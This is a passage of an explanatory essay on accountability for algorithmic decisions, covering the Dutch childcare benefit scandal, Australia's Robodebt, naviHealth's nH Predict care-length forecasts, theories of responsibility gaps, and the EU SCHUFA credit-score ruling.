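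The gap in evidence is worst where officials nearly always follow advice to detain, as ICE officers did. Their decisions produce almost no evidence that could show the advice was wrong, however often the agency updates its tool. The gap also limits accountability, because voters can punish a judge for a release that ends in a crime, but the records will never show whether Keith White would have come to court without spending 83 days in jail.

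## Benefit fraud systems in the Netherlands and Australia

Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit claims did not know a claim's score or why the software had picked it, whereas Kentucky's judges heard a defendant's risk level and could give a reason for ignoring the recommendation. The Dutch reviews were one part of a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. The government resigned over it in January 2021. In Australia, a scheme known as Robodebt used arithmetic simple enough to do by hand, and raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 welfare recipients.

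### What the Dutch model scored

Dutch parents pay for childcare, and the state covers part of the cost, up to 96% for those on low incomes. As Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains, the state pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents may have to return some of the money. The tax authority's benefits office, Toeslagen, runs the scheme.

From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen used a "risk classification model" to choose claims for officials to check. The fullest account is the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister, Alexandra van Huffelen. Each month, before payments went out, the model gave every new or changed claim a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below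 0.2. A claim scored higher the more it resembled earlier incorrect ones. The indicators included income, the number of children, whether the parent was single, and the distance from home to the nursery.

Officials received as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time to check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), puts the number at 100. During the check, Toeslagen held back the first payment on a new claim, sometimes for months. Amnesty International describes this as a suspension of benefits, but according to the ministry, parents who already received the benefit kept their existing payments and waited only for any increase they had requested. The official compared the claim with the legal requirements and, if something seemed wrong, asked the parent for documents. Toeslagen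 said it aimed to catch mistakes early so that parents would not face large repayments later.

### How nationality entered

Toeslagen hired the consultancy Deloitte to help build the model, and finished it in a hurry. On 21 April 2013, a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria were fraudulently claiming Dutch benefits. According to the lower house of parliament's inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), staff completed, tested and launched the model over the long weekend of 27 to 30 April. They wrote no functional design and did not assess the risks to people's data. Deloitte assumed this assessment was Toeslagen's job.

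Experienced staff proposed the indicators, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". A "no" raised the score, while someone with both Dutch and another nationality counted as a "yes". The ministry said it included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in staff's experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes on the forms. The data protection authority found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents who live in the country lawfully can receive the benefit, but the model did not check whether applicants lived there lawfully. The government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. This defence is weak because every "no" was based on the applicant's nationality.

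Another indicator was the age of a person's citizen service number. A number issued long after its holder was born suggests that the holder immigrated, so the model could still pick out migrants after Toeslagen dropped the citizenship question.

Officials also selected people by nationality without the model, using only a database search. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

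### Whether the model reinforced its own suspicions

Toeslagen first trained the model mainly on claims that officials had checked and found correct or incorrect. It later added claims that officials had checked after the model selected them, along with some picked at random. The model's selections therefore influenced its later training data, much as police patrols influence crime records, though this does not necessarily increase any bias in the model.

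Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 claims, and 100 of each group's claims contain an error. Officials suspect the first group, so they check 200 of its claims and only 50 of the second group's, choosing at random within each. They find 20 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. A model that counted only errors, as PredPol counted crimes, would rate the first group four times as risky and direct even more checks to it. A model that also learned from the correct claims would find an error rate of 10% in both groups. Toeslagen trained its model on examples that included correct claims, so the model had a protection that PredPol lacked.

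That protection fails if officials wrongly label claims as incorrect. The ministry admits that Toeslagen wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents, or when its own staff failed to record them properly. Suppose this happens to a tenth of the 180 correct claims checked in the first group and to none in the second. The records will then show 38 errors in 200 claims, or 19%, against 10% for the second group. More checks of the same kind will reproduce the difference. Officials did not know the scores, but they could see an applicant's nationality, so the difference could grow if they became stricter with a group they had learned to suspect.

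The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry states that the model repeatedly selected people of non-Dutch origin, people on low incomes and single mothers, and that this strengthened a "feedback loop" of confirmation bias. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) has a similar heading, "Discriminatory loop". The surviving records do not establish that the bias grew. The ministry gave the inquiry only two training databases, from 2014 and 2019, and none of the results from the model's monthly runs, so the committee could not reconstruct how the model had worked. Deloitte had also warned in 2016 that Toeslagen was not retraining the model regularly, and a model that keeps repeating a bias can only learn to exaggerate it through retraining.

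The clearest evidence about any single indicator concerns citizenship, and it points the other way. Citizenship lost influence over the years because, according to the ministry, the model received more and more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. By October 2018 it no longer helped to predict errors in childcare claims, and Toeslagen removed it. The age of the citizen service number may have partly replaced it as a predictor, but the records are not enough to establish this.

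Other causes could also explain why the same people were repeatedly selected. A separate rule, "high benefit, high risk", flagged everyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year. The poorest parents receive the largest refunds, so the rule mostly selected poor families. In its highest-ranked group, 82.3% had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7.3% of other claimants, and 21.2% did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5%. Van Huffelen wrote that demography explained part of the model's similar pattern but that bias could not be ruled out.

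### How a small mistake became a full repayment

A high score led to a review and a delay. The ruinous debts came from how Toeslagen treated mistakes, however it found them. If a signature was missing, or a parent had not paid their full share of the cost, Toeslagen reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of an earlier parliamentary inquiry, calls this the "all-or-nothing" approach.

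Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000. The state pays €11,000, and the parent should pay the other €1,000 but pays only €600. A proportionate rule would base the benefit on the €11,600 that the nursery received, so the parent would be entitled to €10,633 and would repay €367. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the parent had to repay the full €11,000, even though it had already gone to the nursery.

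The size of the debt could then count as evidence of guilt. Parents could ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford, but Toeslagen refused if it thought the debt arose from intent or gross negligence. A 2016 memo proposed clearing a backlog of some 7,000 requests by automatically applying that label to anyone who owed more than €3,000. The parent in the example would get the label because of the all-or-nothing approach, since a debt of €367 would not have triggered it, and would have to repay about €458 a month for two years. Toeslagen applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The ministry later examined a sample and judged 94% of the labels in it unjustified by current standards.

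The law made this possible but did not require it. It had no hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in exceptional cases, and it left a crucial article unclear, as van Nispen (2024) said when presenting the second inquiry's report. The Council of State, which advises on bills and includes the highest administrative court, had recommended such a clause in 2004. The cabinet refused, essentially because Toeslagen would have to work mechanically and exceptions would slow it down.

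In 2009, Toeslagen asked the state's lawyer whether it could cancel the whole benefit if a parent had not paid their share. The lawyer recommended assessing each case individually and saw room for a proportionate approach, but called the strict reading arguable. Toeslagen chose the strict reading, and the court upheld it. Toeslagen took the rulings as permission to continue, and they then left officials less room to change course. The court abandoned the strict reading in October 2019. The 2020 inquiry concluded that the agency and the courts had reinforced each other for years. This feedback loop is better documented than the one in the model, and it involved only people responding to one another's decisions.

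Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare provider. They assumed that 80% of these parents were at fault, but the inquiry found no statistical basis for this. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, an affected parent, told the 2024 inquiry that all payments stopped at once, without a call or an explanation. Gonçalves Tavares's file later turned out to contain staff conversations about punishing everyone at the nursery and showing no mercy.

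The model mainly affected who came under scrutiny, while law and official practice determined the consequences of a mistake. If Toeslagen had picked claims at random but kept these practices, small mistakes would still have ruined families, though different ones. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents owed, the people flagged would still have suffered discrimination, delays and demands for documents, but far fewer would have faced unpayable debts. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the discriminatory practices it describes.

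The two kinds of harm were connected, however. Toeslagen passed the model's scores to teams looking for fraud, although the model estimated the chance of any error, including honest ones. Management also expected fraud detection to recover enough money to pay for itself, which gave staff a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, calculates benefits every fortnight, while the tax office holds records of annual income. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had long compared the two agencies' records to find people who might have under-reported their earnings. Under Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015 and became largely automated in 2016, a person whose records did not match had to explain the difference, often with payslips several years old. If they could not, the system spread their earnings evenly over the year,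 or the period their employer had reported, and recalculated their benefits.

As an invented example, suppose someone is unemployed for 13 fortnights, honestly reports no income and receives A$500 each time. They then find a job, stop claiming and earn A$2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Their annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates

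supposed overpayment = 13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

The true overpayment is zero. The person owes almost everything they received because they later found work.

Averaging is reliable only if income is steady, which it often isn't for students and casual workers. It can even favour dishonest claimants. Someone who secretly earned A$1,000 a fortnight during 13 fortnights on benefits, and nothing for the rest of the year, would owe A$5,850. Their average income over the year would be A$500 a fortnight, so the system would calculate a debt of only A$2,600.

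The formula did not learn from earlier debts, so there was no feedback loop through training data. Yet it was just as unclear who had decided that the money was owed. The tax office had supplied an accurate annual figure for another purpose, the software had divided it into fortnightly amounts, and the department could say that the recipient had been given a chance to correct the result. In many cases, no official had established what the person earned in each fortnight, although the law based the benefit on fortnightly earnings. As with the missing documents in the Netherlands, the department treated a recipient's failure to disprove the debt as proof that it was owed.

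The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averaged income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention that the law would need to change.

### Who answered in each country

Dutch ministers had several chances to stop the harm to parents. In late 2014, tax officials suggested reclaiming only the parent's unpaid share, and the junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, agreed. The Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, did not want to change the rules, and no proposal reached its minister. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised Toeslagen's treatment of one group of parents. Wiebes told parliament the next month that there was no sign of unnecessary harm. He later testified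 under oath that this answer was idiotic.

After the first inquiry reported, the whole cabinet resigned, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte also led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful use of nationality data. Such a fine establishes who broke the law, but the minister pays nothing personally, and public money moves from one part of the state to another.

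The government promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each. By October 2021, 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination. The 2024 inquiry found that parliament, the government and the courts had failed, and warned that the same thing could happen again "tomorrow". Data-driven fraud profiling continues. NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026) reports that in May a commission urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination.

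In Australia, the tribunal that heard welfare appeals objected to averaging early, but it did so one case at a time and had almost no effect. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, which would have led to a public decision, and continued to use averaging on everyone else. It conceded only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged a debt in the Federal Court. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the court had strengthened the agency's practice by approving it.

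The government then refunded about A$750 million and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that Scott Morrison, who took it to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of the department, had breached the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had already left.

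Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and in February 2025 the commission agreed to investigate. That September, the government agreed to pay Robodebt's victims another A$475 million, which made up most of their compensation. They received it because the Royal Commission, which had the power to demand documents, had strengthened their case by establishing what officials knew.

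### Could nobody have been responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there can be nobody responsible for what it does. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The makers of an ordinary machine meet this condition, and so do operators who use it as instructed. But a learning machine changes its own rules in use, so its makers cannot fully predict its behaviour and its operators cannot fully control it. Matthias concluded that blaming either would be unfair.

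Robodebt cannot be an example, because its rule never changed and anyone could work out its result in advance. The Dutch model comes closer, because it adjusted the weights of its indicators and the reviewing officials could not see why it had selected a claim. Perhaps nobody could have predicted a particular parent's score.

People could have foreseen the harm without predicting individual scores. Staff chose to include citizenship in the model, and the deputy ombudsman questioned it in 2013. Managers launched the model without assessing its risks, and hid the reasons for a selection from the officials who had to review it. Toeslagen adopted the all-or-nothing approach after its lawyer had described a milder one. Chris van Dam, who chaired the 2020 inquiry, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020) that ministers and senior officials could have chosen differently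 at several moments. The missing records limit what anyone can now explain, and the people who failed to keep them are responsible for that.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave a different explanation of why blame is hard to assign. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson called this the problem of many hands, and it can arise without computers.

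In both countries, responsibility was divided, so each participant could point to someone else's decision. In the Netherlands, Deloitte left the data assessment to the benefits agency Toeslagen, and the courts deferred to the agency. The finance and social affairs ministries each had part of the power to change the rules. In Australia, one department was responsible for welfare policy and another for collecting debts, and lawyers' warnings did not reach everyone who needed them. The Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021) records the debate after the Dutch cabinet resigned, in which one member argued that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem.

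That is true as a point about reform, but it can easily become an excuse. Thompson held that officials are responsible for what they contributed, even when many people contributed, unless they were excusably ignorant or had no real alternative. A junior reviewer who knew neither the score nor the reason for it can fairly claim ignorance, but an official who had read the legal advice and then left it out of a cabinet proposal cannot.

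### Did the nearest human take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish proposed a third explanation in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame, despite having had little control, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

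The Dutch reviewers could easily have been blamed for the model's errors, because they had the formal power to correct it but too little information to know what it might have got wrong. However, the official findings focused on ministers, senior officials and institutions. The 2020 Dutch inquiry's terms of reference excluded junior officials. Australia's Royal Commission praised Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer who had warned senior managers that the scheme was creating false debts.

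For years before those inquiries, both governments blamed the people who received the benefits. The Dutch government treated parents as fraudsters over a missing signature, and the Australian government made people disprove debts that the department had never properly established. Like Elish's operators, these people bore the consequences of an institution's errors, but they had no control over the system. The term "crumple zone" describes their position only if it is extended to people a system is used on, and that loses what was distinctive about Elish's operators, who had at least some control.

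### The institution's responsibility

A simpler reply to all three explanations is that the institution was responsible throughout. The data protection authority held the finance minister legally responsible for Toeslagen's use of nationality without needing a theory of machine learning. Amato did not have to identify the official who had calculated the debt, because the Commonwealth of Australia was claiming the money and had to show that it was owed. An agency that chooses to use a formula or model and enforces the result in its own name has made the decision, whether or not any of its staff thought about it.

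This seems right, and it is why victims could get their money back before anyone had established who knew what. But it is only part of accountability. An institution can pay while the people who ran it explain nothing, and the money comes from taxpayers, including the victims. The Tweede Kamer's 2020 inquiry had this in mind when it listed the reasons for the delay in helping parents, which included responsibilities spread over several ministries, and concluded that they could never be an excuse. It found that for too long nobody at the top had taken responsibility for the whole.

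## Forecasts of care needs in US health insurance

The Dutch and Australian agencies at least enforced their software's results in their own names. A US health insurer may have a contractor review how long a patient needs care, and the family may first hear of the contractor when it phones with a discharge date.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer receives a fixed sum for each member and must cover the same basic services as traditional Medicare. The insurer keeps more of that sum when it pays for less care. Nursing homes have had the opposite incentive, and for decades some kept patients longer than necessary.

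One contractor, naviHealth, makes the tool nH Predict. A case manager enters details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The software finds similar patients in a database of 6 million and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Most of what the public knows about the tool comes from a 2023 investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reprints.

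### From forecast to appeal

Dolores Millam broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August, after surgery. Her doctor had told her to stay off the leg for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days, until about 18 August. A couple of days after that date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, she received notice that UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying, although staff were still moving her with a hoist.

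Her daughter appealed to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer, and lost both times. Millam stayed until late October, and her bill came to almost $40,000. In November a judge found that the insurer had given no good reason for ending payment and should cover the whole stay. The official record of the hearing does not mention any argument from UnitedHealthcare. The company declined to discuss the case with Ross and Herman, citing privacy rules.

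The timing suggests that the forecast influenced the decision but does not prove it. Records provide more direct evidence in the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. In 2019, she was forecast to need 16.6 days of care. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in arguing that she no longer qualified for care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so the practice predates the takeover. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents older people in Wisconsin, told a U.S. Senate hearing in 2023 (*Senate Hearing 118-144*) that she repeatedly saw denials arrive just as the forecast period ended.

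### When a forecast becomes a target

At naviHealth, case managers ran the algorithm, gathered the medical records and recommended more care or a denial, and a physician reviewer made the final decision. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 the company expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. The company applied the target to each case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the target allowed them no more than 101 days in total.

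If the forecasts were right on average, a case manager with typical patients could often meet this target without cutting anyone's stay short, but one whose patients happened to be sicker than the software recognised would have had to cut stays short to meet it. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital, so a patient who went back after five days would have made the target easier to meet.

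Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. Others said managers questioned every extra day. One training document suggested that when a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, case managers could reply, "Why would this patient be any different?" The case managers therefore faced a penalty for departing from the software's output, like the judges in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, but here the employer imposed it.

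UnitedHealth replied that medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria, and that the tool only helps families and care providers plan. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only". The company also said the 1% target was one of several measures, used company-wide data, and was not applied to any individual patient's care.

This reply does not dispute that the target existed. Even if a doctor signed every denial, the target could still have influenced which cases reached the doctor and with what recommendation. A doctor's signature also did not guarantee a careful review. In 2021, staff complained that one physician kept overruling their recommendations for more care, and a supervisor answered that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that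 the company was unaware of such complaints and that it trained its reviewers to read the whole file.

### How a shortened stay can confirm the forecast

Suppose the software predicts 20 days for each of four patients, whose doctors would send them home after 14, 18, 22 and 26 days. If the insurer stops paying on day 20 and none of them can afford to stay longer, the recorded stays will be 14, 18, 20 and 20 days.

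| | Doctors decide | Payment ends on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 14 days | 14 days |
| Patient B | 18 days | 18 days |
| Patient C | 22 days | 20 days |
| Patient D | 26 days | 20 days |
| Average stay | 20 days | 18 days |
| Average error of the forecast | 4 days | 2 days |

The cut-off has halved the error without improving the software. It has also lowered the average stay, so if the company retrained the model on these records, the next forecast would be 18 days. With similar patients and the same policy, the one after that would be 17. Further retraining would bring the forecast towards a stable point at 14 days, the time the quickest patient needs, where it would appear to have no error.

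The evidence for such a loop at naviHealth gets weaker at each step. Internal documents show that the target existed. Former employees and a lawsuit allege that staff ended coverage to meet it, which the company denies. No published evidence establishes whether naviHealth then retrained nH Predict on the shortened stays, so that step is an inference. NaviHealth said it built its database over many years from care providers' reports of how long patients received care. It was already managing care for more than 2 million people by 2015, so the database may well include stays it had cut short, but the company has not disclosed exactly where the data came from.

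Patients also do not always leave when their insurer stops paying. Millam remained for nearly three months, and Huberty testified that in nearly all the cases she gave the Senate's investigators, patients went home when their doctors had planned or earlier. If the database recorded those full stays, training on them would have made the model's forecasts longer, but if it recorded only the days that insurers paid for, the forecasts would have become shorter. Huberty's clients also had free legal help, and people without it may be more likely to leave when payment stops.

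The length of a stay is a poor measure of need even when the algorithm has not influenced it. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that it also depends on family support, the patient's home and what the patient can afford. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth, had noticed that many patients stayed for 20 days because of Medicare's rules, which in the traditional program require patients to pay part of the cost after day 20. Scully took this as a sign of waste, but it also means that the predictions of a model trained on past stays would reflect old payment rules as well as the speed of recovery.

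### Denial rates and reversed appeals

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides the best figures on UnitedHealthcare's decisions. The insurer initially denied 8.7% of requests for care in nursing homes and rehabilitation hospitals in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. Its denial rate across all kinds of care hardly changed.

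The steep rise coincided with naviHealth taking over these requests, but the figures don't show how much of it, if any, was due to nH Predict. They cover requests for admission, whereas the forecasts used to cut off Millam and Walter concerned patients already in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare was also introducing other automation at the time. It told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions, and that an internal presentation implying otherwise was wrong. Two naviHealth employees, one current and one former, told Ross and Herman that staff did use the tool to screen admission requests until mid-2023.

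Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They argue that the tool must be wrong because more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. But according to The Hospitalist, they also say in their complaint that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Those who appeal may have unusually strong cases, so the reversal rate does not show how many of the other denials were wrong. It also measures the quality of the denials, not the accuracy of the forecasts.

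Newer government figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of those, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Across all 19 insurers, patients or their care providers appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. They reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials.

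Out of every 100 denials, insurers reversed about 17, upheld one and never reconsidered the other 82. Even if each reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. Insurers also may not be admitting error when they reverse a denial. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that they may do so to keep a case from going to an independent reviewer, because losing there would harm the plan's public quality rating.

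A patient who wins an appeal against the end of coverage may keep it for only a few more days. Gloria Bent told the Senate she won two appeals for her husband, a UnitedHealthcare member recovering from brain surgery, and lost a third after a new denial arrived four days later. He went home with a fever and was in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. NaviHealth said there can be good reasons for repeated denials, for example if a wheelchair ramp the patient was waiting for has been finished.

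### Accurate models that harm patients

A study by naviHealth showing that nH Predict was highly accurate would not settle whether the tool was safe. The hospital model that predicted deaths looked accurate partly because doctors withdrew treatment from patients it rated likely to die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which accuracy even seems to improve. To spare some people with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy, a hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these are the patients who would have benefited, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

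In an invented example, the hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When it treated everyone, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second survived for six months. Without treatment, only 20 of the first group survive that long.

A standard test of such a model compares pairs of patients, one who survived and one who died, and measures how often the model gave the survivor the better chance of survival, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 50%. The model scores 60% before the change and 71% afterwards. It appears to have improved, although twenty more people have died, because the two groups' chances of survival are now further apart.

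Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that when a hospital uses a model this way, giving patients with a good predicted outcome a treatment that helps everyone, the score can never fall, however accurate the model was to begin with. A rising score does not always mean harm. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and began treating the patients with slow-growing tumours, the score would also rise, but because some patients were living longer.

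Checking calibration, the other usual test, would at least show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. However, the usual remedy is to update the model, which would then predict 20%, pass the test and make radiotherapy for these patients look even more futile. The researchers also proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has changed nobody's outcome, and so was not useful for choosing treatments. A model that helps patients can therefore be expected to lose its calibration, as the readmission model did.

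Both checks compare the prediction with what happened to the patient, but the harm is the difference between that outcome and the one the patient would have had with treatment. To measure that harm, a hospital needs to compare patients' health with and without the model, ideally in a randomized trial.

The paper uses a proof and simulations, not patient records, and assumes that the hospital had previously treated everyone or no one. It shows that accuracy checks can miss this kind of harm, but not how often they do. Doctors do use predictions this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare people with a poor outlook from futile treatment, though the paper gives no evidence that the score has harmed anyone.

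With nH Predict, insurers ended patients' coverage because similar people had gone home sooner, not because anyone expected them to do badly. Here too, a match between forecast and actual discharge dates doesn't show whether patients were ready to leave. Falls, deaths and returns to hospital would be better evidence, and some research on such outcomes supports the insurers. *Refusal of Recovery* cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients received less care after hospital than those in traditional Medicare, yet did as well or better. Most of that research uses data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

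### The lawsuit and Medicare's rules

The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, now depends on who made the decisions, not on whether the forecasts were accurate. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinicians would decide coverage (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). The plaintiffs allege that the company broke this promise by using nH Predict. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the contract claims proceed but rejected several others, because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on.

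In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of internal records. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, these include records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' judgement. The case is still far from a verdict. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), from 1 September, allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court had not yet decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action.

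Medicare's rules have long required individual decisions. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge held that nursing home patients are entitled to an assessment of their particular needs, which blanket rules cannot replace. Regulations in force since January 2024 apply the same principle to software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end care on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

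This rule would forbid an insurer from ending someone's coverage merely because day 17 had arrived. It is less effective against a target set for staff, which is never given as the reason for a denial. A clinician could reassess every patient, as the rule requires, while working for a company that penalises long stays. The Senate subcommittee's staff recognised this problem and recommended stronger rules to keep predictive technology from unduly influencing reviewers.

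In June 2026, CMS neither accepted nor rejected the inspector general's recommendations, which included finding out why insurers reverse so many denials. An industry group objected that the figures were out of date. Several insurers had since promised to improve their approval process, and some changes took effect at the start of the year (MedCity News, 2026).

Outsiders will not be able to check those promises soon. KFF reports that CMS began a pilot this year to collect data on approvals and denials for each type of service, and expects to require this data from all plans from 2027, but the data will not be available for several years. CMS is also running a pilot that uses AI to review requests for a limited set of services in traditional Medicare, where patients have rarely needed approval in advance.

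## Credit scores, human reviewers and the legal test of who decided

In consumer credit, as in Medicare Advantage, one company often makes a prediction and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics, and supplies these estimates as scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

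OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The lender could equally have attributed its decision to the score, which it had not calculated and could not explain.

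In 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether SCHUFA had already made a decision about OQ by scoring her.

### When a score is a decision

The answer depended on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind Article 22 to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing.

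Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

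The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that a credit score can itself be the decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA, the credit agency, calculated its scores automatically. The CJEU also held that the scores had a significant effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that produced it has made an automated decision.

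The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of its scoring. The lender might have owed her one, but could not have given it without knowing how SCHUFA had reached the score. Companies could then have avoided Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody complains. They left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

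The ruling suits credit scoring, where a person wrongly refused a loan leaves no repayment record that could prove the score wrong. But it makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what its customers do. A score counts as a decision if the bank rejects everyone below a cut-off, but may be mere information if the bank's staff often lend to low scorers. SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. The judgment also does not define how much reliance counts as strong, so the case of a bank that rejected 70% of low scorers could be argued either way. The CJEU had not interpreted Article 22 before, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out, so its earlier rulings do not clarify this.

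### What a scored person can find out

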